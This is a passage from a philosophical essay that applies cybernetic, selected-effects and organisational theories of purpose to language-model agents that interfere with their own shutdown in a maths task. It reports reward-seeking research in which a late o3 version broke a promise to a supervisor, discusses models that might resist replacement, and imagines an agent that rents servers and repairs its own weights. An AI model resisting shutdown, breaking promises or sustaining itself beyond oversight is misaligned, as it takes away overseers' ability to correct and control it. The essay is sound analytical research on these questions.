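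The same mechanism can regulate a variable that has nothing to do with staying alive. Ashby imagined a mobile homeostat whose limits would make it seek bright light, and Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* explores a robot built on the homeostat's design. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds a confusion in Ashby's thinking on this point. At a 1952 conference, Ashby said that an organism's fundamental task is to keep itself alive, but he compared its regulation to keeping a ship's dials within range, which Nahas says has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. That claim is too strong for ships, since a boiler can explode if its pressure gets too high, but it is true of the homeostat. A magnet that swings past 45° does the machine no harm, and the limit exists only because Ashby set it.

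A feedback loop can come to protect its own running, even when running is only a condition for regulating another variable, if it predicts that being off will leave an error in that variable. This is the instrumental view's means-end argument, stated in terms of feedback. Conant and Ashby bring the two views even closer, because they set out to prove that a regulator needs a model.

### What an agent's loop regulates

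A language-model agent adds its output to a transcript, which it then reads to decide what to do next. By itself, this loop is feedback only in the broad sense that also covers amplifiers. A model that reread its own mistakes and built on them would be in the same kind of loop. For negative feedback, the transcript has to show how far the agent is from a goal, and that distance has to affect what the agent does next.

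In the maths task, shutdown probably does disturb a variable that the agent regulates. Suppose the agent has answered four of ten problems. The request supplies the target and the transcript records the progress, so the gap is six, and each new answer reduces it by one. If a command fails, a capable agent tries again or finds another way. This makes the number of problems answered the natural candidate for the regulated variable. When the shutdown notice arrives, a model that can predict the consequences has evidence that the gap will stay at six, and it can compensate by interfering with the shutdown. After the tenth answer, the gap is zero and shutdown no longer disturbs the variable.

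The request in the transcript works like a thermostat's setting, and experimenters can change it. If the request had been for four problems, the gap would already have been zero when the notice arrived, so an agent that still interfered would have to be correcting for something else. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about their goals, and it includes language models among the systems to test.

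If the agent's own running were the regulated variable, the agent should behave differently in several situations. The table applies only if no disposition to accept shutdown outweighs the correction.

| What happens | A loop that regulates answers | A loop that regulates its own running |
|---|---|---|
| An answer disappears, with no threat of shutdown | replaces it | does nothing |
| Shutdown threatens while problems remain | interferes | interferes |
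| Shutdown threatens after the last problem | allows it | interferes |
| Answering the last problem will itself end the run | answers it | leaves it unanswered |
| With the task complete, a first attempt to stay on fails | made no attempt | tries another way |

The published rates of interference in the maths task belong in the second row, where the two loops behave alike. Even interference after the last problem would not show that the agent has a loop that regulates its running, though it would indicate a self term in the decision inequality. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a snake strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal from the frog to change the movement. A model could likewise react to the word "shutdown" with one learned response and no correction afterwards.

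To show that the agent regulates whether it keeps running, experimenters would have to let the task finish and then threaten the run in different ways. The agent should respond to each threat, try another approach if the first fails, and stop responding once the threat has gone. The evidence would be stronger if the agent gave up progress on its task to keep running. A loop might regulate both task completion and running, in which case the agent would replace the missing answer and also resist shutdown after giving the last one.

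### Taylor's stopped clock

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved, and that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation". As Nahas recounts, Taylor also argued that, by these definitions, a roulette wheel would have a purpose if someone added a weight to it, and so would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, because each would then have a definite final condition.

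In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Nahas notes, however, that they revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted roulette wheel and the compass as examples. The clock that broke down at midnight is easier to exclude, using the criterion of persistence. If somebody had moved its hands forward an hour that evening, it would have broken down with its hands at one o'clock. The clock did nothing to bring about a stop at midnight, so midnight was not its goal.

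Taylor's point about the torpedo is harder to answer. Taylor argued that its goal should be described as destroying the ship, not as the ship itself, but the torpedo steers the same way on either description. An agent that interferes with shutdown in the middle of a task raises the same difficulty. It might be regulating the number of answers, the user's approval or a score it expects someone to give. An experimenter can distinguish these only by creating a situation in which they would lead to different behavior, for example by telling the agent that the user no longer wants the answers.

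Rosenblueth and Wiener set aside questions about what lies behind the behaviour. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being drove the car or sensors and mechanical controls guided it. It may make none to predicting where the car will turn next, but it does matter if we want to know whose purpose the car carries out. Hans Jonas complained that cybernetics confuses having a purpose with serving one.

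### Searching for what does not exist

The 1943 essay's account of purpose requires signals from the goal, but a goal that doesn't exist can't send any. King Arthur's knights can search for the Holy Grail even if there is no Grail. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed this problem in 1918, using the example of someone hunting for a pin that isn't there. According to Nahas, Perry's answer was that the pin is a hypothetical complement to the search, related to it as a hypothetical key is related to the lock it would fit.

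But something has to make it a search for a pin. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. A cat waiting for a bird might crouch in the same way, so the behaviour doesn't fix the goal. An obvious reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways of turning this reply into a definition either have counterexamples or become empty, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real disposition of the system that no list of such conditionals can replace.

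The conditionals are at least easy to check for a language-model agent. An experimenter can take the transcript up to the moment of decision, change one line and rerun the model, hundreds of times if necessary. The experimenter can't do this with a cat at a mousehole, because nobody can restore its brain to an earlier state. For instance, an agent that opens a file describing the shutdown procedure may be looking for a way to stay on or for the cause of an error. If the experimenter removes the shutdown threat from the transcript and the agent still opens the file as often, the first explanation loses most of its support.

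The missing Grail is also less of a problem here. A user may ask for a file that was never on the computer, and the agent can compare each search result with the description in the request. The error signal comes from that comparison, so the file need not exist. This reply conflicts with the original theory, because it places a description of the goal inside the system, while Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to identify purposes from outside. However, an agent could use a representation of a file without having any representation of itself.

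### Thermostats and marbles

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there after a push. It seems to meet both criteria, plasticity and persistence, but few people would say that it has a goal. Ashby's view is open to this objection because he treated adaptive behaviour as equivalent to the behaviour of a stable system. He even claimed that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one move towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely, but many lifeless things do settle down.

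One reply is that the marble is passive, since it moves on energy from the push, whereas a torpedo has an engine. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this defence when they admitted the compass. A better reply is that the marble makes no compensating change. A thermostat has one part that measures the temperature and another that controls the heating, so we can cut the wire between them and the room will get cold. The marble has no such wire, because its position in the bowl alone determines the force that returns it. If we turn the bowl upside down, the marble rolls off, while an ultrastable machine would start trying new settings.

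On the theories Tugby describes, goal-directed mechanisms differ from others only in how complex and adaptable their behaviour is, so a thermostat counts as goal-directed, near the bottom of a scale on which falcons are much higher. This is a serious weakness if "goal-directed" is supposed to pick out things with minds or interests. It matters much less for explaining why an agent interferes with its shutdown, because it means that even an agent that regulated its own running would not thereby show that it feared ending or had an idea of itself as the thing that would end.

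A larger gap in the feedback account is that it can identify the variable a loop keeps within limits, but doesn't explain why the loop regulates that variable, since the account would fit any other equally well. The homeostat regulated its variables because Ashby had chosen where to put the limits. If a language model turned out to correct for threats to its own operation without being asked to, the explanation would have to come from how it acquired that target.

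## The etiological view: purpose as a history of selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping is the heart's function. The etiological view explains the difference by looking at the past. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product. We can draw the same distinction for a model that interferes with its own shutdown. Training may have favoured this behaviour because it kept the system running, or the behaviour may be a by-product of something else that training favoured.

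### From Wright's formula to selected effects

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) describes much of the later work on functions as a refinement of this idea.

Wright's formula needed refining because it counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak meets both of Wright's conditions, yet poisoning people isn't its function. An altered shutdown script that locked out anyone who tried to restore it would also meet both conditions. So an agent's interference with shutdown doesn't acquire a purpose just because it keeps the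 agent running.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander required a history of selection instead. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds that an item has a function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had it. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function on this account. An item's selected effect is the effect that helps explain its existence in this way. Buller gives the standard formulation, in which selection must have favoured the trait "over alternative items" because of that effect.

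Neander's notion of a function distinguishes functions from side effects, such as the heart's noise, and from malfunctions. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. A theory based only on what a thing can do now has trouble explaining what a broken heart is failing to do.

Critics objected that William Harvey identified the heart's function in the 17th century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that the theory is meant to explain what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Chemistry explains what water is in the same way, and people could recognise water long before they knew it was H₂O.

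Godfrey-Smith's later paper *A Modern History Theory of Functions* narrows the relevant history to recent selection, because selection may favour a trait first for one effect and later for another. If wing feathers spread because they kept animals warm, but have persisted because they help birds fly, their function now is flight.

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, dropped the requirement of copying. Neurons don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson holds that this is enough to give them new functions. Trial-and-error learning can also create functions. If an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, the piercing cry gains the function of attracting him. Training a neural network looks much more like these processes than like breeding animals.

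### Whether training counts as selection

Without the copying requirement, the theory again assigns functions to things that have none. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but withstanding the waves isn't the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then pointed out that rocks grinding each other down in a tumbler meet this condition. Garson's revised definition requires things of the same type that draw on common resources, so that what each one uses affects what the others can use. This excludes the rocks in the tumbler, which damage each other but don't use anything up.

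In reinforcement learning on tasks, roughly, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program called the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Dispositions, such as trying again after an error and giving up, compete for probability. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so trying again can become more likely only if other responses become less likely. Calling probability a resource is a stretch, but it seems no greater a stretch than saying that the infant's two cries compete for one voice.

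Millikan's theory reaches a similar result through derived functions, which an item gets from the device that produced it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses how new and learned traits might get functions this way without those particular traits being selected for. If developers design a training procedure to produce models that finish tasks, the resulting dispositions have finishing tasks as their derived function, whatever we decide about populations.

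These two routes can disagree when training favours something the developers didn't want. Garson accepts that a single trait may have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but in an addict, learning may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of those things. Similarly, one stage of a model's training could favour getting past obstacles while another favoured obeying requests to stop. In the decision inequality, the first stage would raise w, the weight on finishing, and the second would raise c, the weight on permitting shutdown. An agent that interfered with shutdown would then be performing one of its functions and failing at another.

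Butlin argues that a system whose weights stop changing after training still acts for its goals, because the learning that shaped its outputs still explains them. This argument applies to a stateless model, since every run starts from weights shaped by many attempts during training.

### What each stage of training retained

In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of human-written texts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. These texts include pleas for mercy, accounts of people escaping death and stories about computers that resist being switched off. Pretraining retains the ability to continue such texts because it improves prediction. The reason can't be that this ability kept anything running. As Butlin points out, the model's outputs at this stage don't affect its later inputs, and predicting that a fictional computer will resist is no more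 likely to prolong the training run than predicting that it will give in.

The model does not seem to have inherited the function of self-preservation from the people who wrote the texts. Their fear of death presumably does have that function, and Millikan allows functions to pass from copy to copy. But people kept the stories because they found them worth reading, and training kept the ability to continue them because it improved prediction. Neither depended on whether the words kept anyone alive. If an agent avoids shutdown because it is playing a computer from one of these stories, the selected effect of what it writes is accurate prediction.

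Reinforcement learning on tasks is different, because each action changes what the model reads next and the score depends on the outcome of the whole attempt. Butlin holds that this kind of learning gives a system goals, whereas learning to give the right answer to each separate input gives its parts only functions. An image classifier has the function of labelling pandas but isn't pursuing anything. A system trained over whole episodes can learn to choose an action that brings no immediate reward because it makes a later reward possible. Training on tasks with tools fits this description, so it could retain a habit of removing obstacles, since attempts that stop at the first obstacle seldom finish.

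Whether it also retained shutdown avoidance depends on what happened during training. Each row in this table describes a possible training history, with invented scores.

| What happened in the attempts | Average score if the model kept going | Average score if it stopped | What training favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interrupted them | – | – | nothing specific to interruptions |
| An interruption came before the task was complete | 0.8 | 0.1 | getting round it, as a means of finishing |
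| An interruption came after the task was complete | 0.9 | 0.9 | neither |
| The same, but the grader marked down runs that ended early | 0.9 | 0.5 | staying on even with no work left |
| Someone asked the model to stop, and the grader rewarded compliance | 0.2 | 0.9 | stopping |

If nothing ever interrupted the attempts, training had no alternatives to select between. An agent with this history that later interferes with a shutdown is applying a general habit of clearing obstacles to a new situation, and on Millikan's account the act has the derived function of getting the task done. If interruptions came partway through, training favoured getting round them, but only because this led to finished tasks. Keeping the system running would then be a selected effect, like the heart's pumping, because it was a step towards a further benefit. Only a history like the one in the fourth row would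 have favoured staying on whether or not any work remained, and that history would give a model a self term in the inequality.

Investigators could use the training records to find out which of these happened. They would need to know how often something interrupted an attempt, what the model did next and what score it got. They should compare attempts by the same version of the model at the same task, since a more capable version might both get round more interruptions and score higher for other reasons. They should also check whether the behaviour became more common as training went on. A better test would be to retrain from an early version, leaving out the attempts in which the model got round an interruption, and check whether the new model still avoids shutdown. Developers could do this, but outsiders generally can't, because they lack the records and early versions.

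### Agents that act as if somebody will grade them

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, did have access to early versions of o3, one of the models that interfered most often in the maths task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they examined versions from four stages of a reinforcement learning run, none of which had safety training. They tested whether these versions were learning to do what their users and developers wanted, or what they believed the grader rewarded.

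Ordinary tests can't distinguish these, because the two usually coincide. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed:

1. They chose a pair of options that are equally good, such as single and double quotation marks in computer code.
2. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one option and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other.
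3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, which didn't mention the preferences, and measured how far their choices differed in the direction of the grader's preference.

The documents had to give the parties conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it, so a model that served its users could look like one that served the grader. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a particular party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It mostly could, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks.

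Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions sided with the grader more often as training went on. The average increase was clear, but on some tasks it was small or uncertain. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, their choices changed much less.

In another, higher-stakes test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did with the documents that said the grader rewards finishing.

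None of these tests involved a shutdown, and the results come from short coding tasks and a single training run, but they bear on what reinforcement learning retains. If training had retained only a disposition to finish tasks, the late version should have broken its promise about equally often whatever it believed about the grader. The large difference suggests that it had learned to aim for the score, and to finish the task when it believed the score depended on finishing.

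This fits the suggestion that agents which interfere in the maths task are acting as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would score them at the end. Nobody will score them, but a list of problems with definite answers, to be solved with tools, closely resembles a training exercise. The etiological view can account for this because a thing can have a function that it has no chance of performing. Millikan gives the example of a mating display that fails to attract a mate. If training retained a disposition because it raised scores, raising scores is still its function in a run without a grader.

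The suggestion also implies that an agent acting for an imagined score would allow the shutdown if it came to believe that the grader rewards this, even with problems left to answer, while an agent with a strong self term would still interfere. Some agents might fit neither description, because a model can learn actions that led to reward without having any idea of a grader. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking, and such an agent might keep clearing obstacles whatever it believed about the score.

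A model could also be motivated by something close to reward rather than by reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking models plausible should find models with similar motives plausible too. For example, a model might care about whatever leads developers to keep it in use. It could behave just like a reward-seeker throughout training but have a reason to resist replacement that a model interested only in the current score would lack. Training records would show what was rewarded, but we couldn't tell from them alone which of these motives the rewards had produced.

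### The same weights without a history

Imagine that a faulty disk fills with random bits that happen to be identical to the weights of o3. This is absurdly unlikely. A model with only a billion weights of 16 bits each is one of 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files. But if somebody loaded the file and gave it the maths task, it would interfere with the shutdown exactly as often as o3 does. On the etiological view, the interference would have no function, because no training had selected anything in the file. (An ordinary copy of o3 is a different matter, since copying is how functions get passed on.)

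Philosophers usually use a person as the example of this problem. In Donald Davidson's version, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by coincidence turns it into an exact replica of Davidson. The replica, called Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy there. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan accepts that nothing in Swampman works properly or improperly. If a cannibal could make good soup from Swampman's brain, being made into soup would be as much the brain's function as thinking. By the same reasoning, answering maths problems is no more the function of the accidental weights than taking up disk space is.

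Many people find this hard to believe because they would say Swampman's heart is for pumping blood. Millikan compares them to people who take fool's gold for gold. Litmus paper turns red in acid, but a neutral liquid that turned it red under some strange conditions still wouldn't be an acid. Complicated, goal-directed behaviour is likewise a reliable sign of a history of selection, since nothing so complex has ever come about without one, but the history is what makes the behaviour purposive. Millikan's argument doesn't depend on how unlikely an accidental double would be.

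This is a reasonable defence of a definition, but Millikan grants that Swampman's inner nature is, at first, exactly like Davidson's, and that we can reliably infer what one will do from what the other does. A history of selection affects behaviour only through the structure it leaves behind. Once we have the weights and the transcript, learning how the weights came about won't change our prediction of whether the agent will interfere. So a history of selection can't be part of the minimal structure that produces shutdown avoidance. It may well explain why real models have that structure, though, and developers can learn from it which part of training to change.

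Ordinary engineering can also produce something like the accidental double. Butlin considers a system that learns to imitate everything done by a system trained with reinforcement learning. The original has goals, but Butlin denies that the imitator does, because its training rewarded it for matching each output regardless of what the outputs led to. Under Millikan's definition, the imitator might also count as having goals, since its habits are in a sense copies of habits that succeeded. Developers do train some models on the outputs of others, so two agents could interfere with a shutdown in the same way and for the same immediate reasons. Philosophers who agree that purpose comes from history could still disagree about whether both agents have a goal.

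Anyone who finds it odd that two identical systems could have different purposes will want a theory that bases purpose on what a system is doing now. The cybernetic view bases it on feedback, and the organisational view ties function to how a system currently maintains itself.

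## The organisational view: purpose as self-maintenance

A heart pumps blood to the other organs, and those organs keep alive the body that the heart needs to keep beating. On the organisational view, this circle gives the heart its purpose. An accidental duplicate of the heart would have the same function as soon as it was pumping in a working body. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object to selected-effects theories on the grounds that a trait's history doesn't show what the trait contributes to the system now.

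If purpose comes from self-maintenance, an agent that avoids shutdown has something of its own to preserve only if its activity helps make or repair the components it runs on. We can check, component by component, whether a language-model agent does this.

### From Kant to autopoiesis

Immanuel Kant described organisms as natural purposes in 1790. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that supporters of the organisational view often trace it to his phrase "organised and self-organising being". In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) credit Kant with separating three kinds of system. Merely physical systems have no purpose, while artefacts have a purpose that comes from a designer or user. A knife's purpose, for example, is to cut, not to keep itself in existence. In an organism, the purpose comes from within because the parts produce and maintain one another.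 Kant struggled to reconcile this with physical laws that involve no purpose.

In the 20th century, Hans Jonas argued that the purposes of living things must lie in how they are constituted. This addresses a gap in the cybernetic view. Mossio and Bich point out that the cybernetic definition of a goal applies equally whether a designer chose the limits on a variable or the system would die outside them. On the organisational view, limits are the system's own when crossing them would end it.

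The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea its best-known form in the 1970s, under the name autopoiesis, or self-production. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (Brown and Vittadello, 2025) gives a later version of the definition, in which an autopoietic system has a boundary that lets only some molecules through. A network of reactions inside the boundary produces the boundary's components, and the boundary keeps the network going by holding its molecules together.

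Maturana and Varela denied that self-maintaining systems have goals. They were objecting to biologists who located an organism's purpose in its genes or its evolutionary past. Mossio and Bich think they should have kept some notion of purpose, because without one it is hard to say how organisms differ from other systems.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Mutual dependence alone is too common to explain purpose. Few people would say that the water cycle has a goal, even though clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds.

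The modern theory therefore distinguishes processes from constraints. A process is a change in matter or energy, such as the flow of blood. A constraint channels a process and stays the same for as long as the process takes. Brown and Vittadello use the example of blood vessels, without which blood would flow in all directions. The vessels change too, but much more slowly, as the body grows new ones, so the same thing can be a constraint over seconds and a product over months.

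In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio defined closure in terms of constraints. Roughly, a set of constraints is closed if each one depends for its existence on another in the set, and another in the set depends on it. Brown and Vittadello adapt this definition to processes, draw each dependence as an arrow, and prove that a closed network must contain a cycle. Take the longest path along the arrows that never visits the same item twice. Something must point to the first item on the path. If it weren't already on the path, adding it would make the path longer, so it must be on the path, which gives a cycle. The proof uses only the arrows, so it works for constraints as well. We can therefore look for a cycle among an agent's constraints to find out whether it maintains itself.

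According to Mossio and Bich, the water cycle fails this test because external conditions determine the course of its transformations. In an organism, the parts that channel its processes also keep one another in existence. They conclude that an organism's goal and its existence are the same thing. It has to act in certain ways to keep existing, whatever anybody intends.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno had earlier given three conditions for a part to have a function:

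1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system makes distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen meets the first and third but not the second, because the body doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call it useful rather than functional. A heart that has stopped pumping fails the first condition and is dysfunctional. A part can have a function without being indispensable. Eyes have a function in a sighted person because many other activities depend on them, even though blind people survive by organising their lives differently.

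### A cell and a candle

In a living cell, we can follow the dependences all the way round. Brown and Vittadello describe these links:

1. The membrane keeps ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules, inside the cell.
2. The right mixture of ions allows new protein chains to fold into their working shapes.
3. Some of the folded proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make the cell's building materials. These include lipids, the fatty molecules that form the membrane.
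4. Other proteins move lipids from one side of the membrane to the other, which helps to keep it intact, so it can go on holding the ions in.

The membrane is a constraint on the ions, and an enzyme is a constraint on a reaction, because each affects a process without being changed by it. Both deteriorate over longer periods, and the cell can renew each only while the other is working. DNA belongs to the same network because it is the template for the proteins the cell must keep making as old ones quickly decay.

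A candle flame also helps keep itself going. It stays hot enough for the wax to burn, turns more wax into vapour, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off the waste gases. But it doesn't make the wax or the wick, and it gradually uses up both. If the wick is damaged, the flame can't repair it.

Supporters of the theory have changed their minds about what the flame lacks. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues held that a flame has closure, but that its parts have no separate functions because they all contribute to a single pattern. On that account, closure was enough for a minimal kind of purpose, so a flame had one. Brown and Vittadello, drawing on later work, say that a candle closes a cycle of processes but not necessarily a cycle of constraints. This account is better because it explains why a flame seems so much less self-sufficient than a cell. Mossio and Bich leave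 open whether simple systems of this kind constrain themselves at all.

### Regulating the risk of breakdown

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a cell that produces itself may still be unable to regulate its risk of breakdown. Such a cell might rebuild its parts while there is sugar around it, then carry on exactly as before as the sugar runs out, until it falls apart. A cell either produces itself or doesn't, and self-production alone doesn't make it respond differently in danger. Di Paolo called the missing capacity adaptivity. An adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limits of its survival and changes what it does before it reaches them.

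*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction by the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A candle flame maintains itself in only one way and can't look for better conditions, whereas a bacterium can sense a chemical gradient, tumble and set off in a new direction.

Regulation can also prevent one part of an organism from damaging another. In *Biological Organization*, Bich gives the example of *Synechococcus*, a bacterium that lives by photosynthesis and also extracts nitrogen. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which is toxic to the enzyme that extracts nitrogen. The bacterium's internal clock keeps the two activities apart, so it photosynthesises during the day and extracts nitrogen at night.

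Adaptivity is the part of the organisational theory that most resembles shutdown avoidance. An agent that reads a shutdown notice and interferes with the shutdown responds to a threat before it is too late, as an adaptive system does. But in Di Paolo's account, an adaptive system regulates the conditions of its self-production, so the agent would count as adaptive only if it produced itself.

### Testing a language-model agent

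The table lists what an ordinary agent depends on while it works through the maths task.

| What the agent depends on | What it does during the run | Does the agent's activity produce it? | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | turn the text into probabilities for the next token | no, training produced them | stored copies |
| Hardware | carries out the calculations | no | technicians and replacement parts |
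| Power | drives the hardware | no | the electricity supply |
| Loop code | sends the text to the model and carries out its tool requests | not normally | developers |
| Transcript | steers the next pass through the model | yes, together with the user and the tools | the system that stores it |

Power is a flow of energy, not a constraint, so its closest counterpart in an animal is food. In Mossio and colleagues' terms, power and hardware are useful to the agent as oxygen is useful to a body. Weights and loop code also fail the second condition for a function, because the agent neither produces nor maintains them.

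The remaining candidate is the transcript. The model writes text, which then steers its next pass. This is a cycle of processes but not a cycle of constraints, because the transcript doesn't help maintain the weights, the hardware or the code that produce it. In this respect the agent is more like a candle than a cell, since other people supply what it needs to keep running.

Even the comparison with a candle overstates how far the agent maintains itself. A flame goes out unless it keeps producing heat, but the text already in a transcript stays the same whether or not the agent is running. Mossio and colleagues suggest that a similar difference may separate artefacts from body parts. An organism can produce both, but only the body parts depend on the organism to maintain them. By this standard, the transcript is closer to an artefact, such as a notebook, than to an organ.

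An agent can also stop without deteriorating. Bich notes that most artefacts can last a long time without doing anything, while organisms can't shut down their own processes. While an agent waits for the result of a tool request, the model may do nothing for it, and a developer could resume the run a month later from the saved text. Hinrichs and colleagues consider the possibility of pausing decisive, because a system that anyone can suspend indefinitely has nothing at stake in continuing. This seems too strong, since bacterial spores, which Bich mentions, come close to stopping and are still organisms. The better reason to deny that the agent maintains itself is that its weights and hardware would last just as long if it did no work.

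Interfering with a shutdown adds one link, because the agent's action helps keep its own process running. But it removes only a single threat and changes nothing in the table. On the organisational view, the models that interfered in the maths task kept a program running without preserving a self. They still avoided shutdown, so closure can't be part of the minimal structure that causes the behaviour. At most, closure is a condition for calling the behaviour self-preservation in more than the behavioural sense.

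### An agent that pays for its own servers

Suppose an agent sold its services online and used the income to rent the servers it ran on. Suppose it also checked its stored weights for damage, restored them from backups and repaired its own loop code. This would create a cycle in which the weights enable the agent to work, the work brings in money, the money pays for hardware, and the hardware runs the weights. The parts would contribute in different ways, as the third condition requires, and a few missed payments could end the cycle.

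A critic could object that the agent would be buying its parts instead of making them, but the theory can't exclude the agent merely because the cycle passes through other people. Mossio and colleagues allow that the noise of the heart might have a secondary function because it helps doctors diagnose patients. The system that keeps the patient alive would then include medicine as well as the body. It is hard to see why a server company couldn't be part of the agent's cycle if a doctor can be part of the patient's.

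Still, some of the agent's activities would count for more than others. Paying for electricity secures a flow of energy from outside, as an animal does when it finds food. Restoring damaged weights comes much closer to what a cell does, because the weights constrain everything the agent does, including the restoring. Retraining itself would bring the agent closer still, because it would then help produce the weights as well as maintain them. Only guarding servers provided by others would count for very little, because stopping somebody from switching off a machine doesn't repair it.

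Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely outside biology. They expect that any physical system complex enough to have it would be alive, or nearly so. This is a prediction, not part of their definition, and an agent that rebuilt most of what it ran on would test it.

The cycle might also close around something larger than the agent. A company sells access to a model and spends the revenue on servers and staff, so the model already helps maintain the company that maintains it. Mossio and colleagues similarly suggest that organisms may be functional parts of "second-order" systems such as lineages or ecosystems, though they admit that no theory of such systems exists yet. If the company is the self-maintaining system, the model may well have a function in it, but so would the model's replacement. The company might last longer by retiring the model, so this kind of closure would give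 the model no reason of its own to resist shutdown.

### Whether the criterion admits too much

In autocatalysis, a chemical reaction makes a substance that speeds up the same reaction. *On the naturalisation of teleology* objects that autocatalysis meets the definition of autopoiesis but has no purpose.

Mossio and colleagues give a partial answer. A set of molecules of one kind that copy themselves contributes to its own maintenance in only one way, so its parts have no functions. But if some of the molecules began to make a membrane that kept the raw materials at a suitable concentration, both the molecules and the membrane would have functions. This distinction is clear, but someone who doubts that the first system has a purpose may also doubt that the second does.

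Hinrichs and colleagues attribute closure of constraints to structures in a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small grains. The grains can arrange themselves into helical strings. The strings channel the flow of plasma, and the flow creates the attractions that hold the strings together. When the flow stops, the strings dissolve at once. Hinrichs and colleagues don't claim that the strings are alive, and they note that laboratory plasmas depend on an external voltage. If closure is enough for purpose, though, the strings have a purpose. Supporters of the organisational view could avoid this result by also requiring differentiated parts or adaptivity, but then closure alone would no longer ground purpose.

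Computers raise the same problem. *Conscious Enactive Computation* (Estrada, 2018) discusses an argument by Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst about the Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. What the head writes affects what it reads later, so the head and tape form a loop, much as a thermostat does with the house it heats. A language-model agent has the same arrangement, with the model as the head and the transcript as the tape. Estrada replies that thermostats and houses don't build themselves, and that the loop between head and tape is closed at only one level.

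Estrada nonetheless wants to put computers and organisms on an equal footing, and proposes a different kind of closure, in which a system passes through a series of states and returns to an earlier one. In Estrada's own example, even water that freezes and then thaws has followed a closed path. An agent could easily do the same, but that wouldn't give it anything to preserve.

### Goals that harm the body

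A different objection is that organisms often pursue goals that do nothing for their own maintenance, or damage it. Reproduction is the obvious biological example. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual that has them, and hope to explain them through second-order systems. That wouldn't help with a smoker who lights another cigarette. *On the naturalisation of teleology* argues more generally that organisational theories can't identify who ultimately benefits from an activity, which is far from obvious in the smoker's case.

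Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, answer that habits, like bodies, maintain themselves. Water cuts a riverbed, which guides more water along the same course and so becomes deeper. Similarly, acting on a habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it. They compare a single habit to a parasite. In their view, only a web of interdependent habits amounts to an identity, and a person's goals ultimately serve to maintain that web.

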